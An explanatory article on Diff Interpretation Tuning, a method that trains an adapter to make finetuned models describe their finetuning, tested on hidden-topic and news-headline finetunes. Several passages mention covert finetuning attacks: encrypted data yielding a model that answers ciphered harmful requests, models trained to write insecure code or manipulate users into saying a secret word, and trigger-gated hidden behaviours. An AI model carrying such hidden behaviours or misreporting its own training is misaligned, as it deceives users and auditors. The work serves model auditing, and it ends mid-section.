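# Avichal Goel's experiments on summarizing knowledge added by finetuning

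## The question and the method: training a model to describe its own finetuning

Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) is a method for making a language model describe, in ordinary words, how finetuning has changed it. Avichal Goel and Tony T. Wang, who share first authorship, developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Yoon Kim and Nir Shavit. They tested it in two experiments. In the second, they finetuned thousands of separate versions of each of two small language models, training each version on 100 invented news stories about a single event. They then checked whether a trained add-on could make a version state the headline its stories were based on, which did not appear in any of the stories.

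The work began as Goel's Master of Engineering thesis, *Learning to Interpret Language Model Diffs*, which Kim advised and Goel submitted in September 2025. The thesis uses a slightly different name for the method, "diff interpretation training". All four released a preprint in October 2025, and Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the final version, *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

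### Finetuning, weight diffs and LoRA

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, learned numbers arranged mostly in large matrices, determine those probabilities. Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text. They can then finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen body of text, for instance to change how it answers or teach it a new subject.

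Finetuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight diff, which contains everything the finetuning did to the model. The diff is unreadable because, for a model with four billion weights, it can consist of four billion small numbers, none of which means anything by itself.

Most of the weight diffs in these experiments have a compact form called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheap substitute for retraining all of a model's weights. Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $U$ and $V$ ($B$ and $A$ in the original notation):

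$$W' = W + UV$$

Here $U$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $V$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training adjusts only $U$ and $V$. Their shared inner dimension $r$, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be, because $V$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers and $U$ turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. At rank 1, finetuning can push each layer's output only along a single direction, by an amount that depends on the input. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 LoRA for it has 65,536. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and matched or beat the quality of full finetuning.

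Cheap finetuning has filled the internet with finetuned models. Hugging Face (2026), a platform for sharing models, had more than 2 million public ones in 2025, and its users increasingly publish finetunes and adapters of their own. People who download such a model often cannot see what data went into it. The large developers are not forthcoming either. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much AI companies disclose, the average fell from 58 points out of 100 to 40 within a year, and companies disclosed least about training data and computing power. (The 2025 edition also added new indicators and new companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.)

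Having the finetuning data does not always help, because it may be too large for anyone to read or deliberately opaque. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, reproduced an attack in which the finetuning examples are either harmless or encrypted, and the resulting model answers harmful requests when they are written in cipher. An inspector who read every line of that data might find nothing wrong, but the weight diff is always available to anyone who has both models.

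### The task

Goel and colleagues make "understanding a weight diff" precise by defining a task they call WeightDiffQA. Given a language model $M$, a finetuned version $M'$, and a plain-language question $q$ about how the two differ, the task is to produce a correct answer in plain language. The name follows LatentQA, a task that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Karvonen and colleagues take up in *Activation Oracles* (2025). LatentQA also requires answers in plain language, but the questions are about a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while it processes a text. DIT's name is modelled on Latent Interpretation Tuning, Pan and colleagues' training method.

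In principle $q$ can be any question, and a method that could answer every question about a diff would give us a complete understanding of it. Each experiment uses only one fixed question, in both training and testing, and the finetunes are so simple that one good answer covers nearly everything there is to say about them.

The main attraction of WeightDiffQA is that researchers can check the answers. In much research on the insides of neural networks, someone proposes that a group of weights has a certain function, and nobody knows independently whether it does. Working out what an unknown finetune has learned is hard, but making a finetune that has learned a known thing is easy. A researcher chooses the answer first, writes training data to match, and finetunes $M$ on it, which produces a pair of models with a known answer. These synthetic finetunes can serve as test questions and, in large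 enough numbers, as training examples.

The attached answer describes what the researchers put into the training data, which the finetuned model may have learned imperfectly. In their first experiment, Goel and colleagues noticed that some models failed to show the trained behaviour when they should have. A wrong description can therefore result from imperfect finetuning as well as from the method describing it, so the scores are best read as lower bounds on how well the method reads what is in the weights.

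### Earlier evidence that models can report on their training

One reason to expect a model to be good at describing its own weight diff is that finetuned models sometimes do this without being trained to. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models finetuned to behave in a certain way could name the behaviour when asked, even though the finetuning data never described it.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of those tests with very small finetunes, each a rank-1 LoRA in a single layer. They finetuned one model to prefer risky gambles, a second to write insecure code, and a third to steer its conversation partner into saying a secret word. They then asked each model about its behavior, for example whether it writes secure or insecure code. The answers matched the training 100% of the time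 for the gambles, 85% for the code, and 66% and 56% for two secret words. So a model can report something about even a tiny weight diff. However, many of the questions required only a single word or number, and several offered options to choose from, which is very different from composing a description. The ability also seemed piecemeal, because the researchers found almost no overlap between the directions in the network's activations that carried the gambling reports and those that carried the code reports.

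Training can improve a model's self-reports. Binder and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data did, which suggests that it used information about itself that the other model could not get from the examples. When the researchers then changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

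Even so, self-reports from a model that hasn't been trained to give them are unreliable. Shenoy and colleagues cite earlier findings that models often misreport their own workings, and in both of Goel's experiments, simply asking the finetuned model what it had been trained on revealed almost nothing.

### How Diff Interpretation Tuning works

DIT trains a model to describe itself accurately. The researchers first build a training set, starting from the answers. Suppose the question $q_i$ is "What topic have you been trained on?" and the chosen answer $y_i$ is "Harry Potter". They instruct an ordinary language model to play a Harry Potter fan and collect its responses to a list of prompts. They then finetune $M$ on these prompts and responses to produce $M_i$, a model whose correct description they already know. Repeating this for $n$ different answers gives $n$ triplets $(M_i, q_i, y_i)$.

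The second step is to train the add-on, a LoRA called the DIT-adapter, written $A$ here. (The abstract on ICLR's page for *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* has "introspection adapter" instead, and Shenoy and colleagues use that name as well.) There is one $A$ for the whole collection of finetunes. At each training step the computer loads a finetune $M_i$, adds $A$ to its weights, feeds in the question, and checks how probable the combined model makes the right answer. It then adjusts $A$ to make that answer more probable. The weights of $M_i$ stay frozen throughout. In symbols, training looks for the $A$ that minimizes

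$$L_{\text{train}}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{SFT}}(M_i \oplus A,\; q_i,\; y_i)$$

The sign $\oplus$ means "with this adapter or weight diff added to the weights", so $M_i \oplus A$ is the $i$-th finetune with the adapter on top. The sum divided by $n$ is an average over all the finetunes. $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual loss in supervised finetuning (training on examples with a given correct output), the cross-entropy. For a model $m$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$ it is

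$$L_{\text{SFT}}(m, q, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{\text{len}(y)} \log P_m(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $P_m$ is the probability the model gives $y_t$ after reading the question and $y_{<t}$. Only the answer's tokens contribute to the loss. Because of the minus sign, a higher probability gives a lower loss. A token given probability 0.99 adds about 0.01, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6.

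The question $q$ and the adapter $A$ are the same in every training example, so the weights of $M_i$ are the only input that varies. If $A$ ignored those weights, it could at best guess according to how common each answer is. To get a lower loss, $A$ has to make the output depend on the weight diff.

The adapter could still memorize the label of each training finetune without learning anything general. To check for this, the researchers last apply the trained $A$ to held-out finetunes and ask the same question. Goel and colleagues reason that if the training loss is very low and the training finetunes are numerous and varied enough, $A$ should also describe new finetunes correctly. The variety matters a lot, and adapters from the two experiments were nearly useless on each other's finetunes. Later researchers have nonetheless kept the basic method. Shenoy and colleagues use the same loss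 for their first stage of training, and so does *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026).

### Adapter or interpreter

A more obvious design would be a separate interpreter, a network that takes a weight diff as input and outputs a description. Goel and colleagues show in an appendix that DIT amounts to this. An interpreter needs an architecture and a way to take in the diff, which contains millions of numbers even as a LoRA. They choose $M$ itself as the architecture because $M$ already makes use of any weight diff added to it, since the diff changes its outputs. The diff can then be added directly to the interpreter's weights, without a special encoder. They train the interpreter with a LoRA, $A$, so the interpreter is $I = M \oplus A$.

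Now let $\delta$ be the weight diff of some finetune, so that $M' = M \oplus \delta$. Feeding $\delta$ to the interpreter gives

$$I \oplus \delta = (M \oplus A) \oplus \delta = (M \oplus \delta) \oplus A = M' \oplus A$$

The middle step holds because applying a diff or an adapter just adds matrices, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Each weight matrix ends up as the original plus the finetune's change plus the adapter's change. A finetuned model with an adapter that makes it describe itself is therefore the same network, with the same weights, as an interpreter that has received a weight diff.

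The finetune's weight change $\delta$ and the adapter $A$ add together as weights, but their effects mix as signals pass through the network's many layers and the nonlinear functions between them. The method depends on this mixing. If the two effects stayed separate all the way to the output, the adapter would push every finetune's answer in the same direction, whatever the finetune had learned.

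Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this design has drawbacks. Once $\delta$ has been added to the weights, the original $M$ is no longer available for comparison, even though the question is about the difference between the two models. The adapter may also disturb the diff it is supposed to describe. It is also unclear whether $A$ detects the changes to the weights themselves or only the activations that the altered weights produce.

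### From hidden topics to headlines

In the first experiment, Goel and colleagues finetuned each model to bring up one topic, such as the NBA, only when a message began with a secret code. They trained a DIT-adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on 100 held-out ones. It named the topic correctly in most cases, without the code in the prompt.

That was a fairly easy test of description, because the answer was a word or short phrase that the finetuning responses referred to often. For example, a model that compares everything to basketball has already been trained many times to produce the word "NBA". An adapter could do well by triggering the hidden habit and reporting whatever topic came up.

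In the news-story experiment, the model has to answer with a full sentence. A headline about a dragon boat race at a summer festival in Vancouver contains an event, a place and an occasion, and a good answer has to combine them correctly. Each story reveals the headline a few words at a time, between sentences of filler, and 100 stories describe the same event in different ways with different incidental details. The adapter has to make the model state what the stories have in common and leave out the rest.

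## How the news-story models and the adapter were made

### Headlines and stories

The full dragon boat headline is "A championship dragon boat race thrilled crowds during Vancouver's multicultural summer celebration." It was written by gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. Goel and colleagues first had ChatGPT list 100 broad categories of news, then asked gpt-4o-mini for about 100 headlines in each. The lists varied in length and totaled 8,860 headlines. Other headlines are about online certificates that change how employers judge applicants, library money that local officials spent on roads, and European folk dances that are catching on in North American cities.

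For each headline, gpt-4o-mini then wrote 100 short news stories, each in a randomly chosen role, such as "skeptical thinker", so that the stories would differ. Goel and colleagues wanted to test whether the finetuned model could put together something it had learned in pieces. They therefore told gpt-4o-mini to cover only a couple of the headline's words in any one sentence and to put filler sentences in between, and they ended the prompt with "NO SENTENCE SHOULD LOOK LIKE THE HEADLINE!" Without these instructions, many stories would probably have opened with a sentence very like the headline, as real news stories do. A model finetuned on those stories would have been trained on the answer dozens of times, and an adapter could have succeeded just by making it repeat a memorized line.

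The paper prints one of the dragon boat stories, which is written in the role of the skeptical thinker and follows these instructions well. Crowds gather in Vancouver in the first of its 16 sentences, but the phrase "dragon boat race" doesn't appear until the fifth. The thrill comes in the seventh, the city's summer celebration in the ninth, the championship in the fifteenth and multiculturalism in the last. In between, the narrator wonders how hard the teams had to train, what large events do to the environment, and how much the city is spending on culture. No sentence mentions both the race and Vancouver.

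A model that repeated any single sentence of this story would therefore give only part of the headline. But nearly every important word of the headline appears somewhere in the story, either exactly or in a close form ("thrill" for "thrilled"), so the model mostly has to choose and combine pieces of the story. This is easier than condensing a long article into an idea that the article never states in those terms.

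The safeguard also depends entirely on the prompt. Goel and colleagues don't describe checking whether the stories followed it, and among 886,000 stories from a small model, some surely contain a sentence close to the headline. A few such stories in a set of 100 would probably matter little.

### One finetune per headline

The researchers used two base models, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Gemma3-4B from Google. Each has about four billion weights, which anyone can download. (The hidden-topic experiment also covered three other models from the same two families, with between one and eight billion weights.)

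For each headline, they finetuned a fresh copy of the base model on 100 pairs of a request and a response. The request is always "Please generate a short news story." and the response is one of the 100 stories. Before finetuning, Qwen3-4B could answer this request with a story about anything, but afterwards it should answer with a story about the event in the headline, such as a boat race in Vancouver.

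The resulting weight diff is a rank-8 LoRA. It changes every linear layer except the embedding layers, which convert between tokens and the network's internal numbers. Qwen3-4B has 252 of these linear layers, seven in each of its 36 transformer blocks. The LoRA adds about 16.5 million trained parameters, roughly 0.4% of the model's size.

Finetuning the news-story models is simpler than finetuning the hidden-topic models because it uses one kind of example and the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The hidden-topic models needed examples with the right code, with a wrong code and with no code, plus a penalty for departing from the original model's answers whenever the right code was absent. Goel and colleagues report an optimizer and a learning rate for the hidden-topic models but not for the news-story models, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for these settings in the source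 code.

### What "knowledge" means in this experiment

Goel and colleagues describe the task as summarizing "finetuned knowledge". This knowledge is one event, told in 100 versions, always in response to the same request. The finetuning data contain no ordinary conversation or general text.

The knowledge is also shallow, because the finetuning mainly gives a model a strong tendency to tell one particular story when given one particular request. The researchers did not test whether a news-story model could use what it had learned, for example by answering a question about where the race took place. Some of the knowledge is not new to the model either. The events are invented, but the held-out headlines mention Toyota, Blue Origin and San Fermín, which presumably appeared many times in the original training data of both base models.

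Such narrow training probably makes the diff easier for the adapter to summarize. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that finetuning on a narrow domain creates strong biases in a model's activations. Simple comparisons of the model before and after finetuning were enough to find these biases and identify the domain. A news-story model is about as narrow as a finetune can be, so its weight diff should contain a strong signal and little that competes with it. If a company finetuned a model on thousands of unrelated documents, the diff would contain many more competing signals. The later project *LoRAcles* is somewhat closer to that case, since its training LoRAs come from small sets of pretraining documents instead of variations on a single event.

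### Training the adapter

Goel and colleagues randomly set aside 100 of the 8,860 weight diffs and trained a rank-16 DIT-adapter on the other 8,760. They trained separate adapters for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B because a LoRA's dimensions must match those of the model's matrices. The question is always "What news headline have you been trained on?" and the correct answer is the headline that the finetuned model's stories were based on.

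The finetuning data has each news-story model tell its story only after the request "Please generate a short news story.", but the adapter has to bring out the event in response to a different question. gpt-4o-mini wrote all 8,760 training headlines, so they give the adapter many examples of the expected answer's length and style, independent of its content.

The exact rank of the adapter may not matter much. When the researchers tried ranks from 1 to 128 on the hidden-topic models, the rank made no significant difference on the original test set. They also varied the number of training models in that experiment, and on Qwen3-4B most of the improvement came from the first 1,200 or so. They report neither comparison for the news stories, where the answers are longer and more varied and might well require a higher rank and more training models.

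The adapter may have trained on headlines about the same subjects as the held-out ones. The 8,860 headlines fall into 100 categories, so an average category contributes about 88 to the training set and one to the test set. Two of the 100 held-out headlines begin with "Remote work policies" and "Remote work trends", so the training set very likely includes several more about remote work. The test therefore measures how well the adapter describes new events of familiar kinds. An adapter that recognized only the kind of event could name a plausible theme, but it would have little chance of guessing a specific event such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver.

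### Cost and parallel training

DIT needs thousands of finetuned models, which sounds expensive. With models and datasets this small it is not. Goel and colleagues report the time per weight diff on one H100, a data-centre GPU made by NVIDIA that cost about $2 an hour to rent in December 2025. Multiplying by 8,860 gives the totals:

| Base model | Seconds per weight diff | GPU-hours for 8,860 diffs | Cost |
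|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.7 | 9.1 | $18 |
| Gemma3-4B | 3.3 | 8.1 | $16 |

The stories cost more than the finetuning. OpenAI charged about $120 to generate them, at about 225 tokens per story and 200 million in total. Both base models use the same stories, so this was paid only once, and the whole collection of 17,720 news-story models cost roughly $155, including the stories. That total excludes training the two adapters, for which the paper gives no figure. Each hidden-topic model took about eight times as long to train as a news-story model (29.1 seconds on Qwen3-4B) because it had more examples and a more complicated loss.

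The low cost per model comes partly from training eight of them at once. A GPU is most efficient when it processes many examples together, and the usual way to arrange this is to give one model a batch of examples. Goel and colleagues instead give eight models one story each. This works because all eight share the same frozen weights and differ only in their LoRAs. For story number $t$, each layer computes

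$$h_t = W x_t + U_t V_t x_t, \qquad t = 1, \dots, 8$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input for story $t$, $h_t$ is its output, $W$ is the frozen weight matrix, and $U_t$ and $V_t$ are model $t$'s two thin matrices. The GPU can compute the first term for all eight stories in one large multiplication. Only the second term differs from model to model, and it takes much less compute. Story $t$ never passes through another model's thin matrices, so its loss changes only $U_t$ and $V_t$, and the eight finetunes stay as separate as if they had run one after another.

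Sharing $W$ also saves memory. At two bytes per weight, eight full copies of a four-billion-weight model would take up 64 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. One shared copy takes 8 gigabytes, and the eight LoRAs together add less than 0.3. Training needs more memory for activations and the optimizer. A batch of eight Qwen3-4B finetunes takes about 30 seconds, which gives the 3.7 seconds per model in the table. Over both experiments, the researchers trained more than 40,000 weight diffs this way.

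### Released materials

The code is on GitHub, and the weight diffs, adapters and training data are on Hugging Face. The project's Hugging Face page, Diff Interpretation Tuning, links to a notebook where anyone can load a finetuned model and try an adapter on it. The weight diffs and adapters have an MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

According to the paper, the weight diffs for all experiments are available, but the file sizes suggest that most of the news-story ones are missing. In November 2025 the Diff Interpretation Tuning folder for the news-story models on Qwen3-4B held 3.38 gigabytes. The rank-16 adapter in it takes up 66.2 megabytes, so a rank-8 weight diff should take up about 33. At that size the folder could hold only about 100 diffs, probably those of the held-out models. The matching folder for hidden topics held 20.2 gigabytes, enough for all 4,760 of its much smaller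 rank-1 diffs.

With these files, an outsider can repeat the test on Qwen3-4B using the published adapter. Training a new adapter would require remaking the 8,760 training models, which would cost about $18 in GPU time. The project has posted only some of its large data files, and if the stories are not among them, generating new ones would add about $120.

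## Scoring, baselines and results

For each of the 100 held-out news-story models, the DIT-adapter produces one sentence, which should be the headline or something close to it. A good paraphrase is also correct, so Goel and colleagues used an LLM judge instead of requiring an exact match. The judge, a language model that compares two texts and returns a number, is o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that reasons before it answers.

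### The judge's five grades

The judge sees the true headline and the predicted one, labelled only as two summaries, and replies with a similarity score from 1 to 5. Its instructions define each grade and list some things to consider, such as whether both sentences name the same key players and actions and whether a reader would come away with the same understanding. Goel and colleagues print one example of each grade, all from the adapter for Gemma3-4B. In slightly shortened form they are:

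| Score | Meaning | True headline | Adapter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nearly identical | Championship dragon boat race thrills crowds at Vancouver's multicultural summer celebration | Vancouver's annual dragon boat race draws over 10,000 spectators to a thrilling multicultural championship |
| 4 | Same main idea | Surge in online STEM certificates changes how employers judge entry-level applicants | Employers accept record number of STEM certificates as requirements for entry-level jobs |
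| 3 | Similar theme, different details | Local officials move library money to road repairs, delaying literacy projects | Local officials delay road repairs after funds go elsewhere |
| 2 | One or two points in common | Coalition gets armed officers removed from school campuses | Coalition gets school uniforms removed from public schools |
| 1 | Completely different | European folk dances catch on in North American cities | European cities take up Scandinavian-style urban gardening to fight climate change |

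The dragon boat answer gets a 5 even though it mentions 10,000 spectators and the headline has no crowd figure. The number may come from some of the 100 training stories, or the model may have made it up. A 5 therefore means the answer contains nearly everything in the headline, but it may also include details the headline doesn't support.

The library answer is a more serious case because in it the roads lose the money that they receive in the headline. The judge gave it a 3 because both sentences are about local officials, road repairs and redirected funds, which fits the definition of that grade. But anyone who relied on the answer would believe the opposite of what happened, so it makes sense to count only 4s and 5s as successes.

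The two lowest examples suggest that the judge gives little credit for shared words. In their full versions, the school headline and its prediction begin with the same eight words, and the prediction is wrong only about what the coalition removed, but it scores just 2. The gardening answer shares "European" and "urban" with its headline and scores 1.

The judge's instructions describe the two sentences as summaries "of the same event", which is false whenever the adapter gets the event wrong and could make the judge lenient. The instructions for the hidden-topic experiment tell the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt, but those for the news stories don't, so average scores from the two experiments are not strictly comparable.

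### Three baselines without an adapter

To find out how much the adapter adds, Goel and colleagues compared it with three simpler methods. Each prompts the finetuned model without the adapter, then has o4-mini turn the output into a one-sentence headline. All three give o4-mini the same five example headlines and require it to match their style closely. One example is about the United Nations regulating autonomous weapons, and another is about the last fireworks factory to supply Bastille Day in Paris.

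For **Base Question**, the researchers ask the finetuned model the same question they ask the adapter: "What news headline have you been trained on?" The model answers at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable next token. The researchers then tell o4-mini that a chatbot was finetuned to output variants of a news story, show it the question and answer, and ask it to guess the story.

**20 Questions** uses the same instructions for o4-mini but gives it 20 questions and answers. The questions are all variations on a single request, for example to "summarize the news stories from your latest model enhancement data" in one sentence. The model answers at temperature 1, drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the answers can differ even when the questions are nearly identical.

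In **Generated Story**, the finetuned model gets the prompt "Please generate a short news story." at temperature 0, with no question about its training, and o4-mini summarizes the story in one sentence.

This last request is the exact prompt used in finetuning, so Generated Story triggers the trained behavior and summarizes the output. An auditor who knew nothing about the finetuning data might not think to ask for a news story. In the hidden-topic experiment, Goel and colleagues gave some baselines the secret code and treated their scores as an upper limit on what prompting could achieve. Generated Story has a similar advantage, but they list it as an ordinary baseline. The adapter also has a version of this advantage, because all its training models were finetuned with the same request.

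### The scores

The average similarity scores over the 100 held-out models were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Base Question | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 Questions | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Generated Story | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| DIT | 4.22 | 4.56 |

Base Question got the lowest possible score on all 200 models. With the adapter added, the same models averaged more than 4 when asked the same question.

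20 Questions did better than Base Question but was erratic. Slightly more than half of its guesses scored 1 on each base model, while 14% on Qwen3-4B and 28% on Gemma3-4B scored 4 or 5. One likely reason is that its questions ask the model to write something short about "news stories", which is close to the finetuning request. Some of these questions may have triggered the trained story by accident, and each of the 20 random answers was another chance for that to happen.

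The serious competitor is Generated Story. Since there are 100 test models, the number of answers with each score is also a percentage:

| Base model and method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Generated Story | 6 | 10 | 7 | 67 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, DIT | 2 | 5 | 8 | 39 | 46 |
| Gemma3-4B, Generated Story | 1 | 2 | 7 | 65 | 25 |
| Gemma3-4B, DIT | 0 | 1 | 8 | 25 | 66 |

Each average follows from its row. For DIT on Qwen3-4B:

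$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 + 0.08 \times 3 + 0.39 \times 4 + 0.46 \times 5 = 4.22$$

If only scores of 4 and 5 count as successes, the two methods are close. DIT succeeded on 85% of the Qwen3-4B models and 91% of the Gemma3-4B models, compared with 77% and 90% for Generated Story. The gap is much larger for scores of 5, which DIT received on 46% of the Qwen3-4B models and 66% of the Gemma3-4B models, compared with 10% and 25% for Generated Story.

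We can work out how much of DIT's lead comes from the 5s. Everyone gets at least 1 point, and an answer earns another point for each grade it reaches above that, so for a score $s$

$$\text{average} = 1 + P(s \ge 2) + P(s \ge 3) + P(s \ge 4) + P(s = 5)$$

where $P$ is the share of answers that satisfy the condition. Subtracting Generated Story from DIT term by term gives

$$\text{Qwen3-4B:} \quad 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.08 + 0.36 = 0.57$$

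$$\text{Gemma3-4B:} \quad 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.41 = 0.45$$

The last term, the step from 4 to 5, accounts for about 63% of the adapter's lead on Qwen3-4B and 91% on Gemma3-4B. So on Gemma3-4B both methods nearly always find the event, and the adapter is better at giving the headline's specific details. On Qwen3-4B the adapter also fails outright less often, with 7% of its answers scoring 1 or 2, against 16% for Generated Story.

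### Sampling error

A different random set of 100 held-out headlines would have produced somewhat different averages. The standard error estimates how different. For an average of $N$ scores whose standard deviation is $S$, it is $S/\sqrt{N}$. On Qwen3-4B this comes to about 0.09 for DIT and 0.10 for Generated Story, and on Gemma3-4B to about 0.07 for each. For the difference between two independent averages $A$ and $B$, the formula is

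$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S_A^2}{N_A} + \frac{S_B^2}{N_B}}$$

which gives 0.14 on Qwen3-4B and 0.10 on Gemma3-4B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so DIT's lead is 0.57 ± 0.27 on Qwen3-4B and 0.45 ± 0.19 on Gemma3-4B. Chance in the choice of headlines is very unlikely to explain either.

These intervals are rough. Both methods were tested on the same 100 models, so it would be better to calculate the error from the difference between their scores on each model. That would probably narrow the intervals, because a headline that is hard for one method is likely to be hard for the other, but the published breakdown has only totals. The intervals also rely on the central limit theorem, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such intervals understate the uncertainty in small tests. In their simulations with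 100 yes-or-no questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A correction of that size matters little when the lead is more than four standard errors.

By the same calculation, DIT's share of 5s is higher than Generated Story's by 36 ± 11 percentage points on Qwen3-4B and 41 ± 13 on Gemma3-4B. For 4s and 5s together, the lead is 8 ± 11 points on Qwen3-4B and 1 ± 8 on Gemma3-4B, and both intervals include zero. The test therefore gives good evidence that DIT reproduces the details of a headline better than Generated Story does, but no clear evidence that it finds the main idea more often.

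None of this covers variation between training runs, since Goel and colleagues report results from only one news adapter per base model. The hidden-topic experiment gives some idea of how large that variation might be. When they doubled the number of training models from 1,165 to 2,330, the average score fell from 4.73 to 4.55, and when they doubled the number again, the score rose to 4.78. More data presumably didn't make the adapter worse, so differences of about 0.2 between two adapters may be noise. DIT's lead over Generated Story is more than twice as large.

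### Why the adapter matches the details better

Goel and colleagues attribute the lead over Generated Story to the extra details in generated stories. A story needs incidents, quotations and numbers that its headline doesn't mention, and o4-mini sometimes includes these in its summary. They also point to imperfect finetuning, since the model's story sometimes leaves out a detail that was in the true headline or includes one that wasn't.

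Extra details and missing details are different problems. A story with too many details still contains the headline, but o4-mini has to pick out which parts belong to it. One story isn't enough to determine whether the environmental cost of a boat race is the news or just something the narrator wondered about. If the story leaves out the summer celebration, no summarizer could restore it.

Sampling more stories, say 20 at temperature 1, and asking o4-mini what they have in common could remedy both problems. Incidental details would vary between stories while the headline's content recurred, and an element missing from one story would probably appear in another. None of the three baselines does this. Generated Story uses only one story, and 20 Questions collects many outputs but doesn't ask for stories. The adapter's weight diff comes from training on all 100 stories, so the comparison is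 partly between one story and a hundred. I expect a pooled version of Generated Story to close some of the gap, perhaps most of it on Gemma3-4B, where the single story already gives the main idea 90% of the time.

Goel and colleagues also tested the hidden-topic models with an agent built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. The agent could send up to 20 messages to both the original and the finetuned model and compare the replies. It did poorly without the secret code, and raising the limit to 100 messages on Qwen3-4B barely helped. That result doesn't carry over to the news-story models, which have no code protecting what they learned. An agent that happened to ask for a news story would see the event at once, and could then ask for more stories.

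### What the adapter knows about headlines

Training also gave the adapter 8,760 headlines as examples of the expected kind of answer, while the baselines gave o4-mini only five.

The judge isn't supposed to grade style, but style and content are hard to separate here. From thousands of examples, the adapter can learn how many facts these headlines usually contain, and that they tend to mention a place or a consequence and rarely an exact number. This helps it predict which details of a story are likely to be in the headline, and an answer needs the right details to score a 5 instead of a 4. Some of DIT's lead may therefore come from learning how gpt-4o-mini writes headlines, and not from reading the weight diff especially well. A fairer test would compare the adapter with a small model trained to turn generated stories into headlines, using the same 8,760 finetunes.

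Practice with headlines can't fully explain the scores, though. Base Question's guesses also followed the style of the examples, and they all scored 1. The adapter for hidden topics, which wasn't trained on news headlines, scored barely above 1 on the news-story models even after o4-mini rewrote its answers as headlines. A news adapter that ignored the weight diff could only guess, and its guesses would not match 100 different events. To average above 4, the adapter has to get information about the event from the finetuned model.

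### Whether the judge favours either side

In the baselines, o4-mini both writes and grades the headlines, which is a concern because language models tend to overrate their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on tasks where a program could determine the correct verdict. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a requirement if they had written it themselves. In a comparison of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding who wrote the text removed only about 8% of the bias.

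If o4-mini has this bias, it raises the baselines' scores and makes DIT's lead look smaller than it is. A weaker effect could raise DIT's scores. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges also give higher scores to models from their own family and to models trained on data the judges generated, and the adapter learned to write headlines from gpt-4o-mini, another OpenAI model. Both effects are probably small here, because the judge compares each answer with a given headline, which leaves less room for bias than scoring open-ended answers.

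Goel and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the judge, but only for hidden topics. They replaced o4-mini with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and scored each guess by how close its list was to the true topic's. On all five models, DIT still beat the baselines that lacked the code. Individual scores sometimes differed a lot from the judge's, because the embedding scores depended more on shared words. The match between "Halo" and "Halo Effect in Marketing" scored 3.54 with the embedding model and 1 with the judge. The match between "Pythia", the title of the priestess at Delphi, and "Oracle of Delphi" scored 2.73 with the embedding model and 5 with the judge.

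Embedding similarity would be a poor substitute for the judge on headlines, because the same words can describe opposite events. The library answer mentions officials, road repairs and redirected funds, as its headline does, so it might well score higher than a correct paraphrase in different words. Grades from people, or from a judge made by another company, would be a better check.

### Models with nothing to report

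For every model in the test, there was a headline for the news adapter to report. Goel and colleagues don't report what the adapter outputs on an unmodified Qwen3-4B or Gemma3-4B, where the right answer would be that there is no headline. An auditor would need to know this, because the adapter's wrong answers look just like its right ones. For example, its incorrect sentence about school uniforms is as fluent and specific as its correct one about the dragon boats.

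Later results suggest that the adapter would do badly on such a test. When Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapters to models without the behaviours seen in training, the models still tended to report behaviours from the training set, especially the unmodified base model. Their training included a second stage meant to discourage invented reports. The news adapter had no such stage, and the correct answer in its training was always a headline, so it was never trained to say that there wasn't one.

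## Does the ability carry over to other finetunes?

An auditor usually can't tell in advance whether an unknown finetune learned a news event, a habit or something else, so the news adapter would help only if it also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. Goel and colleagues had already trained a second adapter on the hidden-topic models, so they tested this by swapping the two adapters and scoring the results.

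### Swapping the adapters

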